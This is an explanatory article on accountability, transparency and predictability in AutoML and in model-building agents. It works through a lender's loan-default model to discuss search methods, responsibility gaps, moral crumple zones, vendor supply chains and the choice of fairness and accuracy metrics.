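# Trustworthy automated machine learning: accountability, transparency and predictability in systems that build models

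## What automated model-building systems do, and what operators must answer for

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that makes some or all of the choices involved in building a machine-learning model. A model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, for instance to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. Specialists used to choose by hand which records to learn from, how to clean them, which learning method to apply and how to adjust it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the AutoML system and decides whether to use its result. Operators have to answer for the model to customers, a board or a court, even though AutoML can leave them with little first-hand knowledge of how it was built.

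### A loan model, built by hand

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. It has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record shows whether the borrower defaulted and what the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, employment and the amount requested.

A data scientist working by hand first settles what counts as a default and what the lender will do with the prediction. They then clean the data, dealing with missing incomes, duplicate entries and amounts in the wrong currency. Next they construct features, the inputs to the model, such as the monthly repayment as a share of income. After that, they choose a learning algorithm, such as a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, or logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Each algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that someone must fix before training,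 such as how many questions deep the tree may go. The full chain from raw record to prediction is called a pipeline.

The data scientist tries several pipelines and compares them, because the first is unlikely to be the best. The comparison has to use loans that the models have not learned from, because a model can memorise its training examples and look better than it is. The lender splits its records into 8,000 loans for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Every candidate learns from the same 8,000 loans, and the data scientist ranks the candidates by how well they do on the validation set. The data scientist uses the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how well the top candidate performs. The validation result can't serve as that estimate, because the candidate was chosen for doing well on those loans and some of that success will be luck.

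Someone building models by hand might try a dozen candidates, while the lender in this example lets an automated system try 200. A run is one complete execution of the system, from data and goal to proposed model.

Some steps are easier to automate than others. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, observe that academic work has concentrated on model development, with scattered efforts on deployment and maintenance. They expect problem formulation, which means deciding what to predict and why, to be the last phase that still needs people.

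### The search problem and the search loop

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave the field its standard formulation. Researchers had long treated the choice of an algorithm and the tuning of its hyperparameters as separate problems. Thornton and colleagues joined them into one, which they named combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

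In words: choose the algorithm and the settings that together give the lowest average loss on validation data. The symbols are these.

- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of algorithms on offer, and $A^{(j)}$ is one of them.
- $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of hyperparameter settings that algorithm $j$ allows, and $\lambda$ is one such setting. $A^{(j)}_{\lambda}$ is the algorithm with that setting.
- $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ and $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ are the training and validation parts of the $i$-th split of the data, and $k$ is the number of splits.
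- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that measures how badly the trained model does on the validation part. In *Auto-WEKA* it is the share of cases the model classifies wrongly.
- "argmin" picks out whatever makes the expression smallest, and $A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}}$ is the resulting winner.

The lender has one fixed split, so $k = 1$ and the average is each pipeline's error rate on the 1,000 validation loans. Using more splits, each with different validation loans, gives a steadier estimate but requires training each candidate $k$ times. Anything the lender leaves out of both $\mathcal{L}$ and the permitted set does not affect the choice. For example, the error rate counts both kinds of mistake equally, even if wrongly refusing a good borrower costs the lender less than lending to a bad one.

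The software uses a search loop to find what the formula specifies. It cannot try every combination of settings, because even a few algorithms produce an enormous number of them. *Auto-WEKA* treats the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, at the root of a tree of settings. Other settings become active only when they are relevant. For example, tree depth matters only once the search has picked a decision tree. The set of pipelines and settings that the system may try is its search space.

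In each iteration, the system picks the next configuration to try using a statistical model, updated as the search proceeds, that predicts the loss of untried configurations. A common rule is to pick the candidate with the highest expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\, 0)]$, where $c_{\min}$ is the best loss so far and $c(\lambda)$ is the uncertain loss of the candidate. Suppose the best pipeline so far misclassifies 90 of the 1,000 validation loans. One candidate will almost certainly misclassify 88, and another is equally likely to misclassify 80 or 120. The first has an expected improvement of about 2 loans. The system tries the second because its expected improvement is 5, the average of a 10-loan improvement and zero, since a worse result counts as no improvement.

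The system then trains the candidate on the 8,000 training loans, scores it on the 1,000 validation loans, adds the result to its history and updates its estimates for the untried configurations. It repeats this until the budget runs out, here after 200 pipelines, and returns the configuration with the lowest loss. One of the two search methods in *Auto-WEKA* picks every second configuration at random, in case the statistical model is misleading. Many later systems finish by combining several strong candidates into an ensemble, which merges their predictions by voting or averaging.

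*Auto-WEKA* applied this to all 39 classification algorithms and the feature-selection methods in WEKA, a free machine-learning package. Across 21 datasets, the resulting models often classified much better than those from standard selection and tuning methods.

### From search to agents that write code

Auto-sklearn, released in 2015, kept the same formulation but started the search from settings that had worked on similar datasets and finished it with an ensemble. AutoGluon, which Amazon researchers released in 2020, relies more on combining models than on searching. It trains a preset collection of models and stacks them in layers, so that later models learn from the predictions of earlier ones. In all three systems, people define the possible models in advance, so the lender can, at least in principle, read the full list of what the system might produce.

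Language models loosened that constraint. *AgentX* (2026), a technical report on a system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou uses to improve its recommendations, sorts the newer work into three categories by how much it delegates. In pipeline automation, a language model works within a workflow, but people still largely specify the task and solution space. In experimental automation, agents write and revise code, run it, read the logs and choose the next experiment. In research automation, they also choose the problem and hypothesis.

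A model-building agent is a language model that writes and runs code to build or improve another model, choosing its own steps. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), these agents usually have tools for inspecting data, editing code, running experiments and reading validation results, and they alternate between using the tools and reasoning in writing. In early versions, the search strategy was in human-written code. An outer program, called a harness, prompted the language model for code, ran it and chose which attempt to develop further.

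The harness now seems to matter much less. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared elaborate harnesses with one long session of a plain coding agent, giving each the same language models, the same hardware and 24 hours. Direct access to files and code execution made by far the largest difference. No added search algorithm or team of agents produced a significant further gain, and with the strongest language models none of four published harnesses outperformed the plain session. Brilliantov and colleagues found in the session logs that the agent ran its own search, sometimes trying unusual techniques and sometimes refining what worked. For operators, this means that the agent now develops its strategy during the run, whereas the strategy used to be written in a program anyone could inspect.

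These agents perform well on the standard test, MLE-bench, which OpenAI assembled from 75 past contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. As *MLEvolve* (2026) describes it, an agent works alone for up to 24 hours and earns a medal if its result reaches the bronze, silver or gold threshold set against the human entrants. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that one such agent won at least one medal in three runs on 54 of the 75 contests, 35 of them within four hours. That count is generous, since one medal in three runs is enough. On a 14-contest subset, Brilliantov and colleagues' plain session had a medal rate of 55.7% and beat about two-thirds of human entries on average.

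The two kinds of system leave different decisions to the operator. With search-based AutoML, the lender supplies the data, the definition of default, the loss and the budget, and chooses or accepts the search space. A model-building agent needs only a task description, data, a metric, a time limit and some computing power. It chooses the features and algorithms, and often also how to hold back validation data and compute its own score. In the experiments of Brilliantov and colleagues, the agent reported validation scores, and the submission with the best score counted. The agent never saw the hidden test results. In the plain session, the submission selected this way scored about 1.9 percentile points below the one that was truly best on the test. With a strategy of many independent attempts, the gap was 6.8 points. The lender should therefore keep its 1,000 test loans where the agent cannot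 read them. Agents can also go wrong in other ways that need separate checks.

It is harder to establish how many organisations use these systems, because recent papers still rely on old surveys. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by the research firm Forrester, in which 61% of data and analytics decision makers at companies already using AI had adopted AutoML. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) cites Kaggle's 2021 survey, which showed use rising. Both surveys predate agents that write their own code.

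The evidence on agents comes from single deployments. In three weeks at Kuaishou, three AgentX workers turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit to launch, worth over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. The system tests changes on live users and can reject those that fail preset guardrail metrics, and people review proposals along the way. So at least one large company has put agents into production with human review, but its results are little guide to what a mid-sized lender could expect.

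### The double black box

A model can be opaque even to the people who built it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) attributes this to the fact that developers set up the learning procedure, but training determines the values of the model's parameters. If a model turns an applicant's record into a risk score, for example, nobody wrote the rule it uses, so developers can't simply look it up.

AutoML adds to the opacity of machine learning. In *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work. Two of them called it a "double black-box", meaning that both the model and the process that had chosen it were hard to see into. Sun and colleagues found that existing platforms mostly explained outcomes, for example by ranking the features that mattered most to the proposed model, and gave little information on how the system had arrived at that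 model.

Either layer can be opaque when the other is clear, and a remedy for one does not fix the other. The lender's run might produce a small decision tree that any loan officer can follow, while the lender has no idea which alternatives the system discarded or how it handled missing incomes. Or the system might provide a perfect log of all 200 trials but select an ensemble that nobody can follow.

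The reason a system is opaque also matters, because it affects whether disclosure would help. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models too complex for anyone to understand and models that are closed because a company owns them. A score that courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend is proprietary, but its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex. Disclosing it would therefore let people understand it, which would not be true of a large ensemble. AutoML platforms can be opaque for both reasons, and Sun and colleagues suggest that vendors treat the search method as intellectual property and may also think ordinary users have no need to see it.

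Some of this opacity arises because automation is meant to free people from certain operations, so making those operations visible can look like wasted effort. Khuat and colleagues argue that AutoML should remove the need for human involvement but still allow it. People who cannot see what the system is doing cannot contribute what they know about the problem, which may make the model worse.

In the meantime, operators devise their own checks. A software engineer in finance told Sun and colleagues that the engineer's company scores the same batch of customers with its established credit model and with the AutoML model, and treats a large difference as a warning. This check is sensible but limited. It detects departures from the old model but doesn't show whether they are improvements or mistakes, and it misses any error the two models share.

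### Transparency, understandability and predictability

Transparency is the availability of information about the data, the building process and the resulting model. Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, ties the term more closely to the operator. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, define it as how well an interface supports an operator's grasp of an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. They sort this information into three levels. The first covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account, and the third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. An operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action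 and its likely result.

For the lender, the system's intent would be the loss it is minimising, and its performance would be the error rates so far. Its plans would be the pipelines it is set to try next, and its reasoning would be its reasons for dropping a whole family of algorithms.

Understandability is the degree to which a given person can grasp the information and use it. A 200-row table of configurations and scores makes the lender's run transparent. A data scientist may see at once that the top twenty pipelines are nearly tied, while the credit manager who has to approve the model cannot follow the jargon. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) borrow this definition from human factors and warn that high transparency need not bring high understandability. More disclosure can even reduce understandability if it buries the fact the reader needs.

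Predictability is the degree to which an operator can say in advance what the system will do and how its model will perform. Explanation, by contrast, usually comes afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a delivery robot that loses a parcel, where a good explanation of the failure does not establish whether anyone could have anticipated it. The same paper compares six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, another as fog thickens, and two others show no simple pattern. Despite the equal averages, passengers can plan around fog but not around failures that seem random.

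Reliability is a separate property that concerns how rarely a system fails. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that a failure can be perfectly predictable. Suppose two of the lender's pipelines each misclassify 90 of the 1,000 validation loans. If one concentrates its errors among self-employed applicants, the lender can send those applications to a human underwriter, which it can't do if the other's errors are scattered. The search loop rates the two as equal because the loss depends only on the number of errors.

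How predictable a system feels can differ from how well people predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people work with a program that labels the sentiment of a text, and varied whether it explained its outputs and how much randomness it contained. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt without changing how often people predicted it correctly. Added randomness made people's predictions worse but did not make the program feel less predictable. A sentiment classifier is very different from a 200-pipeline search, but the result is a reason to test operators' predictions instead of asking how confident they feel.

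### Trust, trustworthiness and accountability

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. For AutoML, Drozdal and colleagues measure it as willingness to deploy a model that the system produced. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that justify relying on it. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) largely agreed that a trustworthy system reliably carries out its intended task, in the same way each time, without unwanted extras. One interviewee compared generative AI to a "genius junior engineer", capable but in need of constant checking because its output is hard to predict. Model-building agents run on the same technology, so consistency is hard for them to achieve.

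People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. A credit manager may approve a model that is unfit for use because its charts look professional, or reject a sound one because a machine built it. Chen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on automation, call the first error misuse and the second disuse. Their aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. More transparency should therefore sometimes lower trust, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable ought to rely on it less. Designers who judge an AutoML interface by how much trust it inspires may be measuring the wrong thing, and this problem recurs throughout the user studies in this field.

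Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court or an auditor. The consequences can be a fine, a veto or only public embarrassment, but Bovens argues that if none are possible, the actor is just providing information.

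This separates accountability from transparency, though people often confuse the two. If the lender publishes the complete log of its 200 trials on its website, the run is transparent. But nobody is assigned to read the log, the lender does not have to answer anyone who does, and nothing happens if the log reveals serious problems. The lender's staff are accountable if a risk committee can question the team and block the model, and the committee will want the log as evidence.

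In Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor is an individual or an organisation. A search program is neither, and no forum can fine or dismiss it. The lender therefore has to answer for its own decisions, such as how it defined default, which loans it included in the data, which loss function it chose and why it released the winning model. It also has to answer for choices that nobody on its staff made, including which features the system constructed and which 199 pipelines the system rejected.

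## Assigning responsibility before a run

Before the run starts, the lender can decide who answers for these choices. People are held accountable for what they have already done, but Bovens points out that those who expect questions adjust their conduct in advance. A data scientist who knows that the risk committee will ask why late payers count as defaulters has a reason to think about it beforehand. If the lender assigns responsibility only after something has gone wrong, nobody will have had that reason, and everyone involved can say the choice was someone else's.

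### Who answers, to whom and for what

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) gathers 242 articles on algorithmic accountability and organises the 93 core ones using the elements of Bovens's definition: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. Wieringa concludes that algorithmic accountability is "a networked account" that follows a system through its life, with several actors obliged to explain their part. *Computer Says No* (2021) applies this definition to organisations. Under it, naming one person as responsible for the finished model is not enough for the lender.

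When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to establish who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, or start with the most senior person, who then questions subordinates. It can also hold any member responsible for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only special cases such as a small cabinet, or judge each person by what they contributed. A court will often deal with the lender as a company. Inside the company, judging people by their contribution is the fairest approach, but it requires knowing who contributed what. This is often unclear after an AutoML run, because the software made most of the choices and the staff left its settings alone.

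The lender also answers to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Its risk committee asks what losses to expect, an auditor asks whether staff followed procedure, and a court asks whether the refusals were lawful. Because the forums apply different criteria, they may reach different verdicts on the same model.

Refused applicants have a strong interest in an explanation but little power over the lender. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that anyone harmed by blameworthy action almost always has sufficient grounds for a place in the forum and the power to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm. On either view, the lender should decide in advance who will respond to applicants' complaints and whether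 that person can reopen a decision.

The actor has to explain their own conduct. Perhaps nobody can say why a model gave an applicant a score of 0.31, but the person who released the model can say why they released it despite that.

A forum also needs a standard to judge by. Bovens's list of elements only implies this by including the passing of judgement, whereas *Accountability in artificial intelligence* lists standards as a separate feature. With AutoML, it matters when the forum sets them. Suppose the risk committee decides before the run that a model may wrongly refuse at most 50 of the 900 good borrowers in the test set. If the model that AutoML selects wrongly refuses 60, it fails. If the committee sees that result before setting a limit, 60 may seem acceptable, especially if the team has already spent its budget.

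The forum can rely on someone else to impose the consequences. In Bovens's example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Likewise, the lender's reviewer can hold the team to account by reporting to an executive who can stop the release. If the executive routinely ignores the reports, the reviewer is not holding the team to account.

### Decisions that change hands

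A data scientist who builds the loan model by hand makes or takes part in nearly every decision and can usually explain the reasons. Automation takes over some of those decisions and leaves others to people, so the lender has to go through them one at a time to assign responsibility.

People still choose the target, which is what the model should predict. A borrower who falls 60 days behind and then repays in full could count as a default or not. The software uses whatever definition is in the data, so if nobody at the lender decides, whoever set up the database has made the choice. Similarly, an employee who leaves error rate in place as the vendor's preset metric has chosen that metric, even if they didn't notice.

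Automation splits responsibility for the data. The lender still chooses which loans to include, but the software may fill in missing incomes or drop incomplete records, choices the data scientist used to make knowingly. The search space used to be whatever the data scientist knew and had time to try. In search-based AutoML, the vendor sets the outer limits of that space, and the lender can usually narrow them. With a model-building agent, the lender instead decides which files, tools and computing power the agent may use.

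Of the decisions that move from the data scientist to the software, the choice of the winning model moves most completely. A data scientist might prefer the second-best pipeline because it is simpler or treats the self-employed more sensibly, but the software returns the top scorer. Someone must then accept or reject that result, and separately decide whether to release the model to real applicants. When one person built the model by hand, that person could vouch for it at both points.

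The table shows one workable way for the lender to divide responsibility. The run lead is the employee who sets up the run on the operator's behalf. The independent reviewer is someone who had no part in building the model. Law and banking guidance may determine some of these roles.

| Decision | Vendor | Data owner | Operator's run lead | Independent reviewer | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
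| Target | No role | Confirms that the records support it | Proposes | Questions | **Decides** |
| Data | Discloses automatic cleaning | **Decides** which records are fit to use | Selects and splits them | Checks | No role |
| Metric | Discloses the preset | No role | Proposes | Questions | **Decides** |
| Search space | Sets and discloses the outer limits | No role | **Decides** within them | Checks | No role |
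| Winning model | Discloses the selection rule | No role | **Decides** whether to accept it | Tests it | No role |
| Release | Reports known faults | No role | Recommends | Can veto | **Decides** |

Each row lists the one person at the lender who makes that choice and answers for it, even if the software carried it out. Most people appear in several rows. Khuat and colleagues observe that the obligations of the people around an AutoML system rarely match single stages of the work, and that some people need fine control while others only need to hear when something goes wrong. The executive in this table can ignore the search space but not the metric, because the metric determines which mistakes the lender will tolerate.

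### The responsibility gap

The table assumes that people can fairly be held responsible for what software did on their behalf. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with learning machines they often cannot. Its premise is that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between suitable alternatives.

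The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so no manual can specify its behaviour. Matthias imagines an elevator that has adapted to a building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, so that the company loses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, so it would be unfair to blame either. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, and concludes that it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

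*The ethics of autonomous technologies* argues that autonomous AI causes no such gap. The reply that matters most to operators is that using a machine is itself an action that people control. Matthias partly concedes this in footnotes, noting that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, and that society chooses to use risky technology when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Matthias treats selling the machine as a separate issue from who is responsible for a particular failure. But it is the main issue for accountability in Bovens's sense, because the actor has to justify a decision such as selling or releasing the machine.

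Philosophers also disagree about whether a responsibility gap would matter. Peter Königs challenged those who warn of such gaps to explain what is wrong with having them. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that admitting a gap already means admitting a problem, so a critic should either deny that gaps exist or accept that they are troubling. Lending seems to support Champagne's view, since an applicant who is wrongly denied a mortgage and can find nobody to explain or correct the decision plainly has a complaint.

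Matthias's argument fails for search-based AutoML when the lender decides whether to release the model. The search finishes before the lender uses the model on any applicant, and the lender can keep the winning pipeline fixed and test it for as long as it likes. Someone therefore controls whether the lender uses that pipeline, even though nobody controls which of the 200 wins.

The argument works better for individual mistakes. Nobody could have known that the model would wrongly refuse a particular applicant, so it would be unfair to blame the run lead for it. Matthias also says that statistics do not help, since knowing that 97% of elevators perform almost optimally does not guarantee that any one of them will. This seems too strong for lending. A lender that expects its model to misclassify 90 applicants in every 1,000 has decided to accept about that many mistakes, and a forum can ask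 it to justify the number.

The argument is stronger for model-building agents. Matthias was particularly concerned about genetic programming, in which simulated evolution produces a program, because it puts machine-written code between programmers and their product. Agents that write whole pipelines do this on a much larger scale. If an agent does something that nobody had reason to expect, it may be unfair to blame the run lead. That excuse is weaker once people know that agents can fail in a certain way, because operators can then guard against that kind of failure even if they cannot predict each instance. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) similarly treats assigning responsibility as a matter of policy that has to take account of how learning machines work.

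The responsibility gap is widest for models that keep learning after release because, as Matthias notes, a machine that learns by trial and error in live use is bound to make mistakes there. The lender can avoid this by freezing each version and reviewing the next before it goes live.

Matthias rejects the suggestion that a human expert should check the machine. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Similarly, some firms buy AutoML because they have no data scientist. But a lender needs an expert to check each model, not every loan, and an outside reviewer could do that. A lender that can't arrange a review can keep its existing credit rules, since lenders made loans long before AutoML. Matthias thinks society has no such alternative for tasks like planetary exploration.

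### The moral crumple zone

Holding deployers answerable creates a risk that an organisation will satisfy the requirement on paper by finding someone junior to sign. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

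In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with a filter that helped set off the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

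In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish argues that aviation has divided control between people and software without dividing responsibility in the same way, since US rules still make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft.

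These cases suggest that the lender should name a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to refuse the model. The Three Mile Island operators lacked information and, according to Elish, the authority to correct the fault. The Air France pilots had enough information to recover, but little practice at flying by hand and only minutes to act.

Suppose a credit manager receives a one-page chart of scores on Friday for a model that the lender has already promised to launch on Monday. The chart leaves out how the model performs on self-employed applicants, and the manager wouldn't know to ask. The manager fails all four parts of the test, so their signature would only provide someone to blame. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction between active and passive agency in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*. People have only passive agency if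 the system gives them little explanation or nobody has told them what could result from its intervention, even though the organisation chart may show a human in charge.

One person has to meet all four conditions. If only an executive has the authority and only a data scientist has the technical knowledge, nobody is in a position to refuse. This is why the reviewer in the table has a veto. The lender can check whether anyone has ever used the veto to get some idea of whether it is real, although an unused veto might just mean that the models were good. If nobody meets all four conditions, the executive who set up the approval process should answer for the release.

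Elish draws mainly on highly publicised accidents, and the analysis concerns public blame in the United States more than legal liability. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine caused massive overdoses and the blame went to the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had established the fault. A bad loan model may be closer to this case, since it does its harm gradually over thousands of decisions. The lender's junior staff may therefore be less exposed to blame than a pilot, provided that someone investigates before assigning it.

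### When a vendor supplies the system

The reviewer may have no information about what happens outside the company. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) examine AI that organisations buy as an online service, including services for building models. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a chain of suppliers beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but may know nothing beyond that.

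Even companies next to each other in the chain know different things. The vendor knows how its software cleans data and chooses models, but may not know that the lender will use the result to refuse mortgages. The lender knows its applicants, but typically cannot inspect the vendor's system or find out how it was tested. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can do one reliably. They suggest that vendors could ask customers how they intend to use the service, as banks do, but admit that this would tell vendors about only the next step or two in the chain.

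A bought-in agent can involve a longer chain of organisations. The lender might buy an agent from a software firm that uses another company's language model on a third company's computers. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in such a chain can add system prompts (standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour) and can see only its own. If the software firm has told the agent to prefer methods that train quickly, the lender may get a model from a narrower search than it paid for and never learn why. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that the links between organisations remain poorly documented, so researchers can't offer much help in tracing them.

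Some faults arise from the interaction of two companies' decisions, neither of them obviously bad. Suppose the vendor's software drops records with missing incomes, which is reasonable for most datasets, and the lender's old forms did not ask self-employed borrowers for their income. The resulting model has learned nothing from self-employed borrowers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives such interactions as one reason accountability fragments. It proposes allocating responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the user's obligations. On that basis, the vendor should answer for failing to report the dropped records, and the lender for failing to count how many were left.

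Contracts often prevent this allocation. Cobbe and colleagues note that a customer depends on a large vendor much more than the vendor depends on any one customer. The vendor can therefore offer standard terms that disclaim liability and let it change or withdraw the service at will. Matthias has come to see the responsibility gap partly as a problem of power, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

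For a private lender, any duty the vendor has to explain itself may come mainly from the contract. If the contract includes neither that duty nor a penalty, the vendor is not accountable to the lender in Bovens's sense, even if its support staff are helpful. Before buying, the lender should ask for the disclosures in the vendor column of the table and for notice whenever the vendor changes the system. If the vendor refuses, the lender's reviewers will not have the information they need to reject a model, and the executive who signed the contract should answer for that.

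## Setting the goal and limits of the search

Once the lender has settled who makes each decision, those people choose the metric, the search space, the data split and the stopping rule. Each choice excludes some models, and the search optimises only what the lender sets. The lender can therefore predict a good deal about what the winning model will be like, though nobody can know beforehand which of the 200 pipelines will win.

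### What each choice rules out

Accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, can be a poor metric for lending. If 900 of the 1,000 test borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone is 90% accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy averages the model's success rates on good borrowers (here 100%) and defaulters (here 0%), so the same model scores 50%, too low for the search to select it. The lender can also weight errors by their cost. If a default costs five times as much as a lost customer, each missed default can count as five errors.

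The choice of metric can change which product looks better. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compares AutoGluon with a rival system, H2O, on 28 datasets with two possible outcomes. AutoGluon's best model had higher accuracy on 24 of them, but H2O's had higher balanced accuracy on 21.

A search space sets firm limits on the form of the result, whereas a metric only steers the search. If the lender allows only decision trees up to five levels deep, the chosen model will apply at most five tests to any applicant. If it removes postcodes from the data, no model can use them directly, though other features may carry the same information. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) notes that some techniques improve fairness scores by randomising predictions, so two identical applicants could get different answers. A lender that could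 not defend this to a court should exclude those techniques. A model-building agent is not confined to a list of permitted pipelines, so the lender has to check afterwards whether the agent followed any instructions about method.

The data split determines which failures the search can detect. If the validation set contains no self-employed borrowers, a model that performs badly on them won't score any lower. Having only a few cases from a group is nearly as bad. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 validation loans belong to a minority group and a model approves 80 of them. Chance alone could easily move that approval rate by 8 points either way, so the lender can't tell whether a 5-point difference between groups is real. Weerts and colleagues recommend splitting the data so that each group makes up the same share of every part, and collecting extra cases from very small groups if possible.

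The stopping rule can affect which models the search finds. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that methods designed to produce compact models take significantly longer to train. A tight time limit can therefore unintentionally exclude the most readable candidates. A limit on the number of pipelines is easier to reproduce than a limit in minutes, because a faster computer gets through more pipelines in the same time. Hardware can also limit the search. Woźnica and colleagues gave both systems two hours for each split of the data, but had to cap H2O at 20 models because their server ran out of memory.

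### Weights, limits and trade-offs

Lenders usually want more than accuracy. Suppose a run on a harder set of loans produces three candidate models, and the lender also cares about the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants.

| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap | Score, weight 0.1 | Score, weight 0.2 | Score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 12 points | **82.8** | 81.6 | 72.0 |
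| B | 83% | 5 points | 82.5 | **82.0** | 78.0 |
| C | 81% | 2 points | 80.8 | 80.6 | **79.0** |

A search for accuracy alone returns A, which makes one more correct decision in every hundred than B but has more than twice B's approval gap. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to add a second aim. Below, $\lambda$ is a configuration from the search space $\Lambda$, $c_1(\lambda)$ is its error rate and $c_2(\lambda)$ is its approval gap, both in percentage points.

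A weighted sum merges the two aims into one number:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; c_1(\lambda) + w\, c_2(\lambda)$$

This ranks models in the same order as accuracy minus $w$ times the gap, which is the score in the table. The system returns A with a weight of 0.1, B with 0.2, and C with 1. The result changes from A to B at 1/7 and from B to C at 2/3. The weight is the number of points of accuracy that the lender would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Someone has to choose it, because loan data can't determine how much a narrower gap matters.

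The effect of a weight also depends on the units. If an employee enters the gap as a fraction (0.12) and accuracy as a percentage (84), the system returns A because the gap barely affects the score, even with a weight of 1. Karl and colleagues note that much of the research on tuning for several aims ignores this problem or works around it without explanation.

Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, tried a weighted sum of performance (0.8) and fairness (0.2) on three public datasets. They report that fairness improved by 14.5% on average and predictive performance fell by 9.4%, but the results varied between datasets. On a census dataset, fairness hardly changed. On credit-card data, the largest gap between subgroups in how often the models predicted default fell from 49 percentage points to 34, but the models caught 26% of defaulters instead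 of 37%. Simões and Correia chose 0.8 because it gave the best trade-off in preliminary tests, but a credit-card company might prefer a different one.

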